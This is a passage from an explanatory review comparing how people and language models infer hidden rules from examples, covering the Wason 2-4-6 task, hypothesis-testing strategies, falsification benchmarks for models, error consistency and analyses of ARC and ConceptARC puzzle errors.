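which is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. Tamkin and colleagues compared everyone with an ideal learner that guesses until the tie breaks and is always right afterwards. Such a learner is right about 97% of the time after five examples.

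People and models all fell short of the ideal learner, even the model that outperformed people. The human participants did about as well as two models without feedback training, one of which had only 6.7 billion weights. But the ideal learner has an unfair advantage because it knows from the start which two features to consider. A person who reads "The duck is in the canyon" might also wonder about the length of the sentence or the first letter of "duck". People may have fallen short partly because they were considering more possible rules.

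Feedback training helped the largest model a lot but made a smaller one worse. Tamkin and colleagues guessed that the feedback data included some vague instructions followed by examples, from which a large model could learn to use the examples to work out the rule. To test this, they tuned the 175-billion-weight model that had not had feedback training on 272 sets of examples covering four of the six features, then tested it on the other two.

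That was enough to close the gap with the best model, and the tuned model seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control model had the same kind of training, but only one feature varied in each set. For instance, the sentences might mention both animals and people but only indoor places. This model didn't improve at all. Since the test features were new to both models, the successful one can't just have learned to favour particular features. It seems to have learned to check which of two features predicts the labels.

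A model that could label the sentences could not always describe the rule it was using. Tamkin and colleagues gave the two best models twenty examples and then asked them to name the withheld category. The models sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns but mostly failed on the other features.

A model's preference can also depend on details that a user might not think about. In a more practical test, Tamkin and colleagues gave one of those models two examples of a command that creates storage on Amazon's cloud servers. Both examples were for people with Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. The next request was for someone with a name of a different origin, such as Margaret Richards. The examples fit the rule "always use Japan", but they also fit "use a region that matches the name". The model switched to another region far more often for white American names than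 for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the one in the request almost eliminated the switching. In a long command, though, a user could easily overlook the wrong region and never think to add that example.

### Equal scores, different preferences

Two hypothetical learners take AmbiBench's two-example test without a useful instruction. One always sorts the sentences by whether they mention an animal or a person, and the other by whether they are set indoors or outdoors. If each feature is the intended one half the time, both learners score 50%, even though they disagree about every test sentence. With twenty examples, their preferences still differ as much, but both may score close to 100% because the examples make the intended feature clear.

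In the wudsy data, the model with the higher score matched people's preferences less closely. Loo and colleagues tuned one copy of Gemma-7B on people's answers and another on the correct labels. The copy tuned on correct labels got 93% of the shapes in the last quarter right, better than people or the other copy. But it explained only 58% of the variation in human answers, compared with 85% for the copy tuned on people. Ellis found the same trade-off when tuning the hybrid purely for accuracy, which took it slightly past human performance but made it a worse match for people.

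Both cases compare a more accurate learner with a less accurate one. The two networks that Lake and colleagues trained on the wudsy task make a cleaner comparison because they were equally accurate and differed only in how well they predicted people's answers. When the rule was "the only blue or green object in the set", some people seemed to use the simpler rule "blue or green", accepting these objects even in sets that contained several of them. The tuned network leaned towards the simpler rule more than the untuned one did.

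## How people and models test a rule they have guessed

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher chose the examples and the learner had only those to work with. A learner who can propose new cases, or ask the user what they meant, has a way to find out which rule is right. How well that works depends on which cases the learner thinks to try.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule relating the three numbers. To discover the rule, students proposed other sets of three numbers, or triples, and wrote down a reason for each. Wason told them whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

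The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". The most common first announcement was "going up in twos", a sensible guess. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 161,700 increasing triples, and only 96 of them go up in twos. If Wason had drawn 2-4-6 at random from the triples that fit the rule, the size principle would favour "going up in twos" by almost 1,700 to 1. But Wason had deliberately chosen a rule much broader than the obvious ones.

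One 19-year-old student tried 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103. All of them fit, and she announced that the rule was adding two. When Wason rejected this, she tried 1-5-9 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was also wrong. After trying 6-10-14, 7-11-15 and 2-25-48, she announced that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the averaging rule in different words. She tried four more triples and gave up after 45 minutes.

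Her first nine triples were increasing and evenly spaced, so they fit both her rule, "evenly spaced", and the true rule, "increasing". Because she had picked them herself, this was weak sampling, and each yes left the odds between the two rules unchanged. Her last two triples, 12-9-8 and 77-75-71, were unevenly spaced but also decreasing, so they fit neither rule, and each no was consistent with her rule. To tell the rules apart, she needed a triple that was uneven and increasing, such as 1-2-10.

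A 25-year-old student found the rule in nine minutes.

| Triple | Her reason for trying it | Did it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 12-24-36 | Last digits are even and go up in twos | Yes |
| 8-10-12 | Even numbers going up in twos | Yes |
| 2-6-10 | Even numbers going up in fours | Yes |
| 6-4-2 | Even numbers going down in twos | No |
| 2-6-8 | Even numbers going up | Yes |
| 8-54-98 | Even numbers going up | Yes |
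| 1-17-23, 1-18-23 and 1-2-3 | Numbers going up | Yes |

She kept changing some feature of the triples that had fit the rule. The triple 6-4-2 didn't fit, which showed that order mattered. The triple 2-6-8 did fit, which showed that the gaps between the numbers could differ, and so did 1-17-23, which showed that the numbers didn't have to be even.

Only six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually did. Those six had tried an average of 8 triples before announcing, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. Wason also compared each student's triples with the reasons the student had written down. The ratio of triples that contradicted those reasons to triples that agreed with them averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that contradicted their own reasons.

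After hearing that their first rule was wrong, ten of the 22 students gave the right one at their second announcement. But just over half of the triples that students tried right after a rejection fit the rejected rule. Psychologists came to call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than evidence that could refute it.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

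Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought the name "confirmation bias" was misleading. They argued that people make *positive tests*, trying cases that their guess predicts will fit the rule. A *negative test* is a case that the guess predicts won't fit. Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows this for someone who guesses "going up in twos".

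| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 2-4-7, which fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1-3-5, which doesn't fit | None |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1-3-5, which doesn't fit | 4-6-2, which fits |
| Decreasing numbers | Entirely wrong | 6-8-10, which doesn't fit | 7-4-2, which fits |
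| Going up in twos | Correct | None | None |

Wason's students faced the situation in the top row, where positive tests can never reveal the mistake. They couldn't have been in the "decreasing" row, because 2-4-6 had already ruled it out. A learner usually doesn't know which row applies, so Klayman and Ha asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases fit the true rule, and that the guess also covers 100 cases, 60 of them correctly. A positive test then refutes the guess 40 times in 100. A negative test has to find one of the 40 missed cases among the 900 that the guess leaves out, a chance of about 4%. In general, if the guess and the true rule each cover a share *p* of all cases,

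chance that a positive test refutes the guess / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

Positive tests are therefore the better choice whenever the true rule covers less than half of all cases, provided the guessed rule covers about as many cases as the true one. Klayman and Ha think this is common, since people mostly investigate unusual things. For example, to check a theory about who catches a rare disease, it is more useful to examine people with the suspected risk factors than to look for patients among everybody else.

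In Wason's task, the guessed rule, that the numbers go up in twos, fits far fewer triples than the true rule, that the numbers increase. Hardly any random triples go up in twos, while about one in six is increasing. A student who tried six random triples would therefore have had about a 67% chance of getting at least one yes to a triple that didn't fit the guess.

A change of wording can make the task much easier. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), who told people that each triple was either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying yes or no. DAX triples were the increasing ones. People did far better, although they made even fewer negative tests. They treated MED as a second rule and made positive tests of it too, and a positive test of one rule is a negative test of the other.

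### Language models and hidden rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's task for language models. Each run began with a triple that fit four rules. For example, −77, 75, −47 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "positive and negative numbers" and "at least one multiple of three". Each of these was the hidden rule in a separate run, so a model couldn't succeed every time by always guessing the same one. In each run, the model guessed the rule and proposed a triple 45 times. It learned whether each triple fit the hidden rule, but not whether its guesses were right.

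The study tested eleven models, counting each of three Qwen3 sizes twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each model completed 80 runs. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with extra instructions. Every model made more positive than negative tests, with between 0.14 and 0.72 negative tests for each positive one. GPT-4o succeeded in 11% of runs, always on its first guess, so its tests never led it to the right rule.

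Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* asks the learner to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. *Dual-Goal* is the DAX and MED version of the task. The table gives average success rates.

| Models | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
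| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is an average across the two instructions and covers only the models with reasoning. Dual-Goal made models without reasoning perform worse.

### What the share of negative tests leaves out

Models that made more negative tests tended to succeed more often. But all three Qwen3 models succeeded more often with reasoning switched on, even though a smaller share of their tests were negative.

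| Qwen3 model, without → with reasoning | First guess right | Success by the end | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1% → 9% | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| 14B | 18% → 13% | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
| 32B | 23% → 15% | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

With reasoning, the two larger models were right less often at the start but more often by the end. They must have got more out of the testing stage, either by choosing better tests or by revising their guesses more sensibly afterwards. The ratio can't measure this, because it counts every test that doesn't fit the model's guess, even one like 12-9-8 that refutes nothing. It also gives no credit for useful positive tests, which were valuable for narrow hidden rules such as "all cube numbers". That rule covers about one triple in 11,000, while "at least one odd number" covers seven in eight.

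Training provides better evidence that the choice of tests matters. Jhaveri and colleagues trained the 32B model on tests it had produced under Think-in-Opposites. Its success rate without the instruction then rose from 41% to 64% of runs. The instruction helped less, however, when they gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of possible rules and said that all were equally likely. The 8B model still rose from 69% to 78% success. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the 14B and 32B models, but the 14B model stayed at 79% success and the 32B model rose only from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think this version was so easy that it left less room for improvement. Another possibility is that the instruction helps partly by getting a model to think of other rules, which the list already supplied.

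*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used games designed so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, a model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule was "animals". In 100 games, the best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded 75% of the time. Models that relied on positive tests did much worse (a correlation of −0.78). Klayman and Ha's table predicts this for narrow guesses, so the result doesn't show that negative tests are better in general.

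The stronger reasoning models in these games made more negative tests than the models without reasoning, unlike Qwen3. But Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, so the Qwen3 comparison is better evidence of what reasoning itself changes. Guessing the wrong kind of rule also caused failures. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling, instead of their meaning.

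### People and models on the same task

The 72% of Wason's students who eventually succeeded can't be fairly compared with the models' 6% to 78%, because the tasks were too different. The students were tested on one rule and given a misleading example, while the models were tested on 16 rules. The students chose when to announce a rule and were told whether it was right. The models had to guess every turn and were not told whether they were right, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct. Students had up to 45 minutes, and models had up to 45 turns. The two studies also calculated their ratios differently. Wason compared each written reason with all later triples, while Jhaveri and colleagues compared each triple only with the latest guess.

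Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Participants could place any of four objects on a machine and see whether it switched on. They had to work out which objects mattered, and whether the machine needed all of those objects or any one of them. The table shows how often they got both parts right, based on 51 people and 24 runs of each model per rule.

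| Learner | Machine needs all | Machine needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

The "all" rule is harder because a success is more ambiguous. If the machine switches on with objects A and B together, it may have needed only A, only B, or both. Someone who guesses "both" has to try each object alone, which is a negative test.

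Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top people on this rule, but they define the top people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average participant, and when it succeeded on the "all" rule, it needed slightly fewer tests than people did (10.4 against 11.2).

Choosing the tests also seems to help people learn from them. Another group watched the tests that the first group had chosen and saw the same results. On the "all" rule, 45% of the watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had done the testing. People probably choose tests that address the possibilities they are considering.

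In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), players build scenes out of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. Nineteen people won 73% of their games, while agents built on general image-and-language models won 8% to 36%. The two groups' results are not fully comparable, because people played six of the 28 rules and the agents played all of them. The agents also had to interpret pictures, and the scenes they proposed were less informative than random ones.

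Before seeing each result, players predicted whether their scene would fit the rule. People were right 54% of the time, while one type of agent was right up to 81% of the time but won far fewer games. Low accuracy isn't necessarily bad, because players learn little from a test when they already know how it will turn out.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that reasoning models often kept using the rules they had learned even after noticing that new observations contradicted them. More recent results look better. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 people, who thought aloud as they played, with language-model agents on the same 25 video games, with no instructions for either group. In successful games, people corrected 11 of the 15 wrong beliefs they had voiced about how a game worked, and models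 corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in both cases.

People and models both often tested specific ideas, but people explored without one in mind more often than models did. These exploratory moves are neither positive nor negative tests, so a ratio of positive to negative tests would leave them out.

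## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Making the same mistakes can mean several things. When people and models learned unfamiliar video games, both corrected about three-quarters of their wrong beliefs, but they may have started with quite different beliefs.

| Kind of agreement | What a person and a model have in common |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | They solve the same share of the puzzles |
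| The same items found hard | They tend to fail on the same puzzles |
| The same kinds of error | Their rules go wrong in similar ways, for example by being too simple |
| The same wrong answer | They give identical wrong answers to the same puzzle |

Equal accuracy is the easiest similarity between people and models to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that they make the same mistakes. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025), Parab, Lu and colleagues studied 100 rules that each turn one list of numbers into another. Their system had a language model propose 64 candidate rules in words, condense them to eight and write programs to test them. As the examples accumulated, the system learned about as many of the rules as people did. But the comparison uses only totals, so people and the system may have struggled with different rules.

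### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image recognition, Geirhos and colleagues measured whether two solvers fail on the same items. *Error consistency* starts with how often the two solvers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. It then corrects for how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

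Suppose a person solves 80% of the puzzles and a model solves 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the puzzles and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so they will agree on 56%. If they actually agree on 70%, their error consistency is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. Unrelated mistakes give 0, and a negative value means that the two solvers tend to fail on different puzzles. Only equally accurate solvers can reach the maximum of 1. The person and the model here can agree on at most 80% of the puzzles, so their error consistency can be at most about 0.55.

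Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. Two solvers who fail the same puzzle count as agreeing even if their answers are completely different, so the measure shows whether they find the same items hard, but not whether they give the same wrong answers.

A score of 0.32 is also hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are with each other. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of solving each easy puzzle and a 50% chance of solving each hard one, and half the puzzles are easy. Two people will each solve 70% on average, so their expected agreement is 58%. They will actually agree on 82% of the easy puzzles and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. Their error consistency is only 0.19, even though they find exactly the same puzzles hard. Their disagreements come from chance, which a model can't predict any better than another person can.

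Agreement among people therefore sets a practical ceiling on how closely a model can agree with them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and vision models group the parts of an image. Error consistency between its ten human participants averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A model could in principle exceed this ceiling, because the paper compares each model with the average of all ten people, which is less noisy than any one of them. In the example with easy and hard puzzles, a model that solved every easy puzzle and no hard ones would score 0.40 against people who score 0.19 against each other.

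*LAION-C* (2025), another test of vision models, reports error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, and treats these as signs of a large difference because the maximum is 1. The top of that range looks fairly human compared with a ceiling of about 0.49, although that ceiling comes from a different task.

### The ARC puzzles

The most detailed comparison of errors in rule inference uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each of its 800 public puzzles gives a few pairs of coloured grids to learn from and a new grid to transform, as in ConceptARC. A wrong answer in ARC is a whole grid, which may reveal something about the rule behind it, whereas a wrong answer in the number game is only a mistaken yes or no.

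*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on ARC puzzles, giving most of them five each. Participants had three tries per puzzle and learned only whether each try was right. On average, they solved 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% of the 400 evaluation puzzles within three tries, and 59.9% and 47.8% on the first try. Because some participants dropped out, the three-try averages could be anywhere from 73% to 77% for training puzzles and from 56% to 69% for evaluation puzzles, depending on how those participants would have done. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person.

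The AI systems of 2024 did much worse than people, and their errors seemed different. LeGris and colleagues measured how far each wrong grid was from the correct one, relative to the size of the grid. The average was 0.19 both for people and for two systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. People's wrong grids differed from the systems' by 0.25 on average, which the researchers took as clear evidence that the errors were substantially different. But they don't report how much two people's wrong grids differ, so we can't tell whether 0.25 is more than the usual difference between people.

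Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell had a similar impression in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). When people failed a puzzle, they made a careless slip, gave up and copied the input, or clearly grasped the idea but applied it slightly wrong. The errors of GPT-4 and the best ARC programs were harder to understand. Both studies predate reasoning models, the best of which now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles.

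### From a wrong answer back to a rule

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to infer which rule might have produced a wrong answer. For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that carries out the intended rule. They gave a language model this program, the puzzle and one wrong answer, and asked it to edit the program to make it produce that answer. The model could change up to two, four or eight lines, with five tries at each limit. They then ran every edited program and kept those whose output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten cells or more.

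In one puzzle, the intended rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer made a different shape red. A program that picks the rightmost shape to be red reproduces that answer.

The researchers first removed answers that probably didn't reflect a wrong rule, such as blank grids, copies of the input, and grids within two cells of being correct. That left 7,402 wrong attempts by people on 723 puzzles, or about ten per puzzle, of which nearly nine were different on average. Since people seldom give the same wrong answer as each other, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to give the same wrong answers as people.

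LeGris and colleagues also collected wrong answers from two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at high, medium and low reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before answering. Each version tried each training puzzle ten times.

The edited programs reproduced 49.1% of people's wrong attempts and between 51.5% and 62.8% of the models'. Starting from the intended rule therefore helped explain about half of each group's errors. On the training puzzles, an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced only 26% of people's attempts, about half as many as the language model's edits did.

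The other half of the errors remain unexplained. Explaining them may take more edits, or they may not follow any coherent rule. The method also works poorly for rules more elaborate than the intended one, because an edit can replace a line but not add one.

Reproducing a wrong answer doesn't settle which rule the solver used, because a wrong answer, like the examples, can fit more than one rule. The method found a median of two programs for each wrong grid from a person. As a test, the researchers altered programs themselves to make 148 wrong answers. With up to three edits, the method reproduced all but one of these answers, but it found the exact program that produced the answer only about two-thirds of the time.

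### How the wrong rules go wrong

The rules behind people's errors were usually simpler than the intended ones. On the training puzzles, the programs that reproduced these errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals. Some of this reduction comes from the method, since edits often make other lines unnecessary. But the programs became only 5.2% shorter when LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to correct answers. In one extreme case, the solver had to find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern matched the cells around it. A program for one common wrong answer always uses the same reflection, which makes fourteen lines of the original unnecessary.

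The models' rules were also too simple, especially when the models reasoned less. On puzzles that both people and models got wrong, GPT-OSS's programs at high effort were 18.6% shorter than those for correct answers, and at low effort they were 29.3% shorter. Qwen3.5's programs were 11.9% shorter.

The most common error was making a change depend on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. It accounted for 45% of people's reproduced attempts on the training puzzles and 43% to 64% of the models' reproduced attempts on the shared puzzles. Another 12% of people's attempts left out part of the procedure. These labels are approximate because a language model assigned them. The whole process correctly labeled about three-quarters of the 148 artificial errors.

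Colouring the rightmost shape red fits the first two examples in that puzzle but fails on the third, so it is a partial-match rule. An *alternative rule* fits every example and differs from the intended rule only on the test grid. Across both sets of puzzles, partial-match rules accounted for 20.9% of people's reproduced attempts and alternative rules for 1.7%. The table compares people and models on the training puzzles. The last three columns show percentages of the wrong answers that the method reproduced.

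| Solver | Right on one try | Wrong answers reproduced | Partial-match rule | Alternative rule | No clear relation to the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 22% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 34% | 7.3% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72% | 54% | 33% | 6.7% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 20% | 1.8% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25% | 63% | 15% | 1.1% | 33% |

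GPT-OSS at medium effort is closest to people in both its accuracy and the kinds of errors it makes. The two more accurate versions more often used rules that fit at least some of the examples. This could be because they fail on different puzzles, so the researchers looked only at the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models had made at least one error that the method could reproduce. The pattern was much the same, with partial-match rules making up 40% of the errors for Qwen3.5 and 20% for GPT-OSS at low effort.

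About three-quarters of people's reproduced errors match a program that fits none of the examples. If these programs are the rules people used, they could have rejected most of their wrong rules by checking any one example. But some people may have understood the examples and then made a mistake on the test grid, which the method would still describe as a different rule.

People's partial-match rules were more likely to fit the first examples than the last ones. On the training puzzles, 41% fit only the first example or examples, and 17% fit only the last. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people work through the examples in order and stop once a rule seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first, so a rule that misses a later complication would still fit the early ones.

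The models' results give some support to the second explanation. Across all its errors, GPT-OSS showed the same bias towards the first examples at every effort level. On the 56 shared puzzles, though, it showed this bias only at high effort. Qwen3.5 showed no clear bias in either case.

### Different puzzles, similar errors

People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34 across the 400 training puzzles, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of models.

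Noise in the human scores explains only part of the low correlation of about 0.3. About twelve people tried each training puzzle, and the spread of their first-try scores suggests that even a perfect prediction of how hard each puzzle is for people would correlate with those scores at only about 0.85. Qwen3.5 also made no errors, or only trivial ones, on 255 of the puzzles, so its scores don't show which of those were harder for it. The agreement among models is less impressive than it looks because three of the four versions are the same model at different effort levels.

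ConceptARC shows a similar mismatch. Beger and colleagues found that o3, working from text, got 75.6% of the grids right, about the same as people, who got 73%. But o3 did much better than people on counting puzzles (80% against 61%) and much worse on puzzles about removing stray cells from a picture (47% against 89%). Across the 16 concepts in the test, models did not reliably do badly on the same ones as people.

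Part of this may be due to how much work it takes to produce an answer. To remove a few stray cells, a model has to write out the whole grid again, while people could copy the grid with a button. Counting puzzles often need only a short row of cells as an answer.

When people and a strong model fail on the same puzzle, their errors look alike. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, using only the operations that each edited program added or removed, and tested them on the 56 shared puzzles. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random model error as more model-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.74 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS at low effort, depending on the type of classifier, but 0.57 to 0.63 for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS at high effort, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

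That doesn't prove the errors are the same. The classifiers used only counts of operations, and they had fewer errors to learn from for the stronger models. The researchers did find some general differences between people and models. People skipped a drawing or recolouring step in about 12% of their errors, compared with 2% to 9% for the models. The models more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, which appeared in 10% to 16% of their errors and about 5% of people's.

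### Agreement on other tasks

On some tasks that involve only words, the items that are hard for people and for models overlap more closely. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested 160 problems that required inferring a likely explanation. The share of people who solved each problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did, after controlling for problem length. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. People and models were given the same text in this study, whereas in ARC people saw coloured pictures and models were given grids of digits.

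The model that Loo and colleagues tuned on people's "wudsy" answers also shared many of their mistakes, but the tuning gave it an advantage.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday cause and effect. In one question, soup is on a table and someone turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models both often got this wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so people and models that missed the same question gave the same wrong answer. People who saw a question again tended to repeat their error, which suggests the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention.

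But the most accurate models' answers were less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people. The model whose answers matched people's best, Gemma-4-12B, scored only 61%.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used a formal theory to create logic problems and predict which fallacies people would commit on them. Among models that users rated more highly in chatbot comparisons, a larger share of errors matched the predicted fallacies.

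The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Studdiford and Lupyan compared accuracy over all the questions, so a model looks less like people whenever it correctly answers a question they get wrong. The fallacy study looked only at a model's wrong answers. A stronger model can make fewer human-like mistakes even if they make up a larger share of its errors. The ARC results fit this, since the stronger models outscored people but their errors were the hardest to distinguish from human ones.

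### How often a wrong answer fits every example

An alternative rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer. In the ARC data, such rules accounted for only a small share of the errors the method could reproduce, for both people and models. Their share was highest for the two most accurate versions, perhaps because a solver that checks its rule against every example has fewer other ways to fail.

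However, the method may be missing many of them. The share was much higher among the rules that Beger and colleagues collected on ConceptARC. When o3 worked from text and drew the wrong grid, 52% of its stated rules fit every demonstration but weren't the intended ones. The figure was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The two studies also used different puzzles, models and methods. LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs that were a few edits from the intended one and no longer than it. An elaborate rule, such as Gemini's ranking of shapes by size and then by the digit for their colour, would be hard to find with that search. But they ran each program on the examples, which is a stricter test than reading a rule and judging that it fits. The true share for models could well lie between the two sets of figures. There is no second estimate for people, because the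 ConceptARC study collected their rules only when they got the grid right.

Alternative rules are much more common in letter-string puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, most people say *ijk* should change to *ijl*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But the rule "replace the last letter with *d*" also fits the example, and it gives *ijd*. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), found that 39% of people's errors on such puzzles came from using a different rule. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest group of errors was simply wrong answers.

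*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) found that every model sometimes applied a rule too literally, which neither adults nor children did. This was one of the most common errors for GPT-4o and Gemma-2 27B. Following an alternative rule can therefore distinguish models from people as much as any other kind of mistake.

### Right answers from unintended rules

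A solver can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. Parab and colleagues had another language model check whether their system had considered the intended rule. When that rule was missing from both the original 64 proposals and the condensed list, the final program still gave the right answer in 37% of cases.

Beger and colleagues measured this for people and models on ConceptARC. The models in the table used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. An "unintended" rule fits all the demonstrations but misses the intended idea, and a "wrong" rule fails to fit at least one of them.

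| Solver and format | Grids right | Unintended rule, among right grids | Wrong rule, among right grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73% | 3% | 4% |
| o3, text | 76% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 10% | 9% |
| o3, images | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 6% | 33% |

With text, 27% of o3's right answers came from an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. The researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%, still far below o3's.

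Some of the unintended rules relied on coincidences. In several puzzles, shapes are stacked on top of one another and the question is about the one at the bottom. For one of these, Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape often looks sparse, so the rule worked on the demonstrations and the test, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense. When models were given stacking puzzles as text, 71% of their rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended.

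Other rules used the digits that stood for colours in the text version. In one puzzle, o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the larger number. The numbers were arbitrary, but in the demonstrations the colour to be replaced happened to have the smaller number. People saw only colours, so they couldn't have used this rule. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from digits, which nobody has tested.

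In a preliminary experiment, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" lowered GPT-5.2's score on one set of ARC puzzles from about 79% to 65%. The researchers think the model had become too used to the digits in training. Another possibility is that the symbols are harder for a model to read as a grid. In either case, a good part of its score depended on which characters were used, which has no bearing on the rule.

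Showing the puzzles as images removes the digits but doesn't eliminate shortcuts. As the table shows, 30% of o3's right answers from images came from unintended or wrong rules. The percentages for Gemini and Claude are unreliable because each model got only about 30 grids right.

With images, the more common problem was that models stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. Grid scores therefore underestimate how well these models grasp the intended ideas when the puzzles are images, and overestimate it when they are text.

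People also mentioned objects and shapes more often in their rules, while models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. Models mentioned objects less in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people didn't, so people seem to have missed the intended idea in a different way from models.

A single answer is weak evidence of how a model approaches a puzzle, though. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. The researchers themselves classified rules more consistently. When four of them independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 85% of the time.

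### Ten test grids instead of one

Asking solvers to state their rule in words is slow, and someone has to judge each answer. Testing them on more grids can also expose an unintended rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a solver who had missed the idea could still be right half the time. Someone who guessed on ten such grids would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts.

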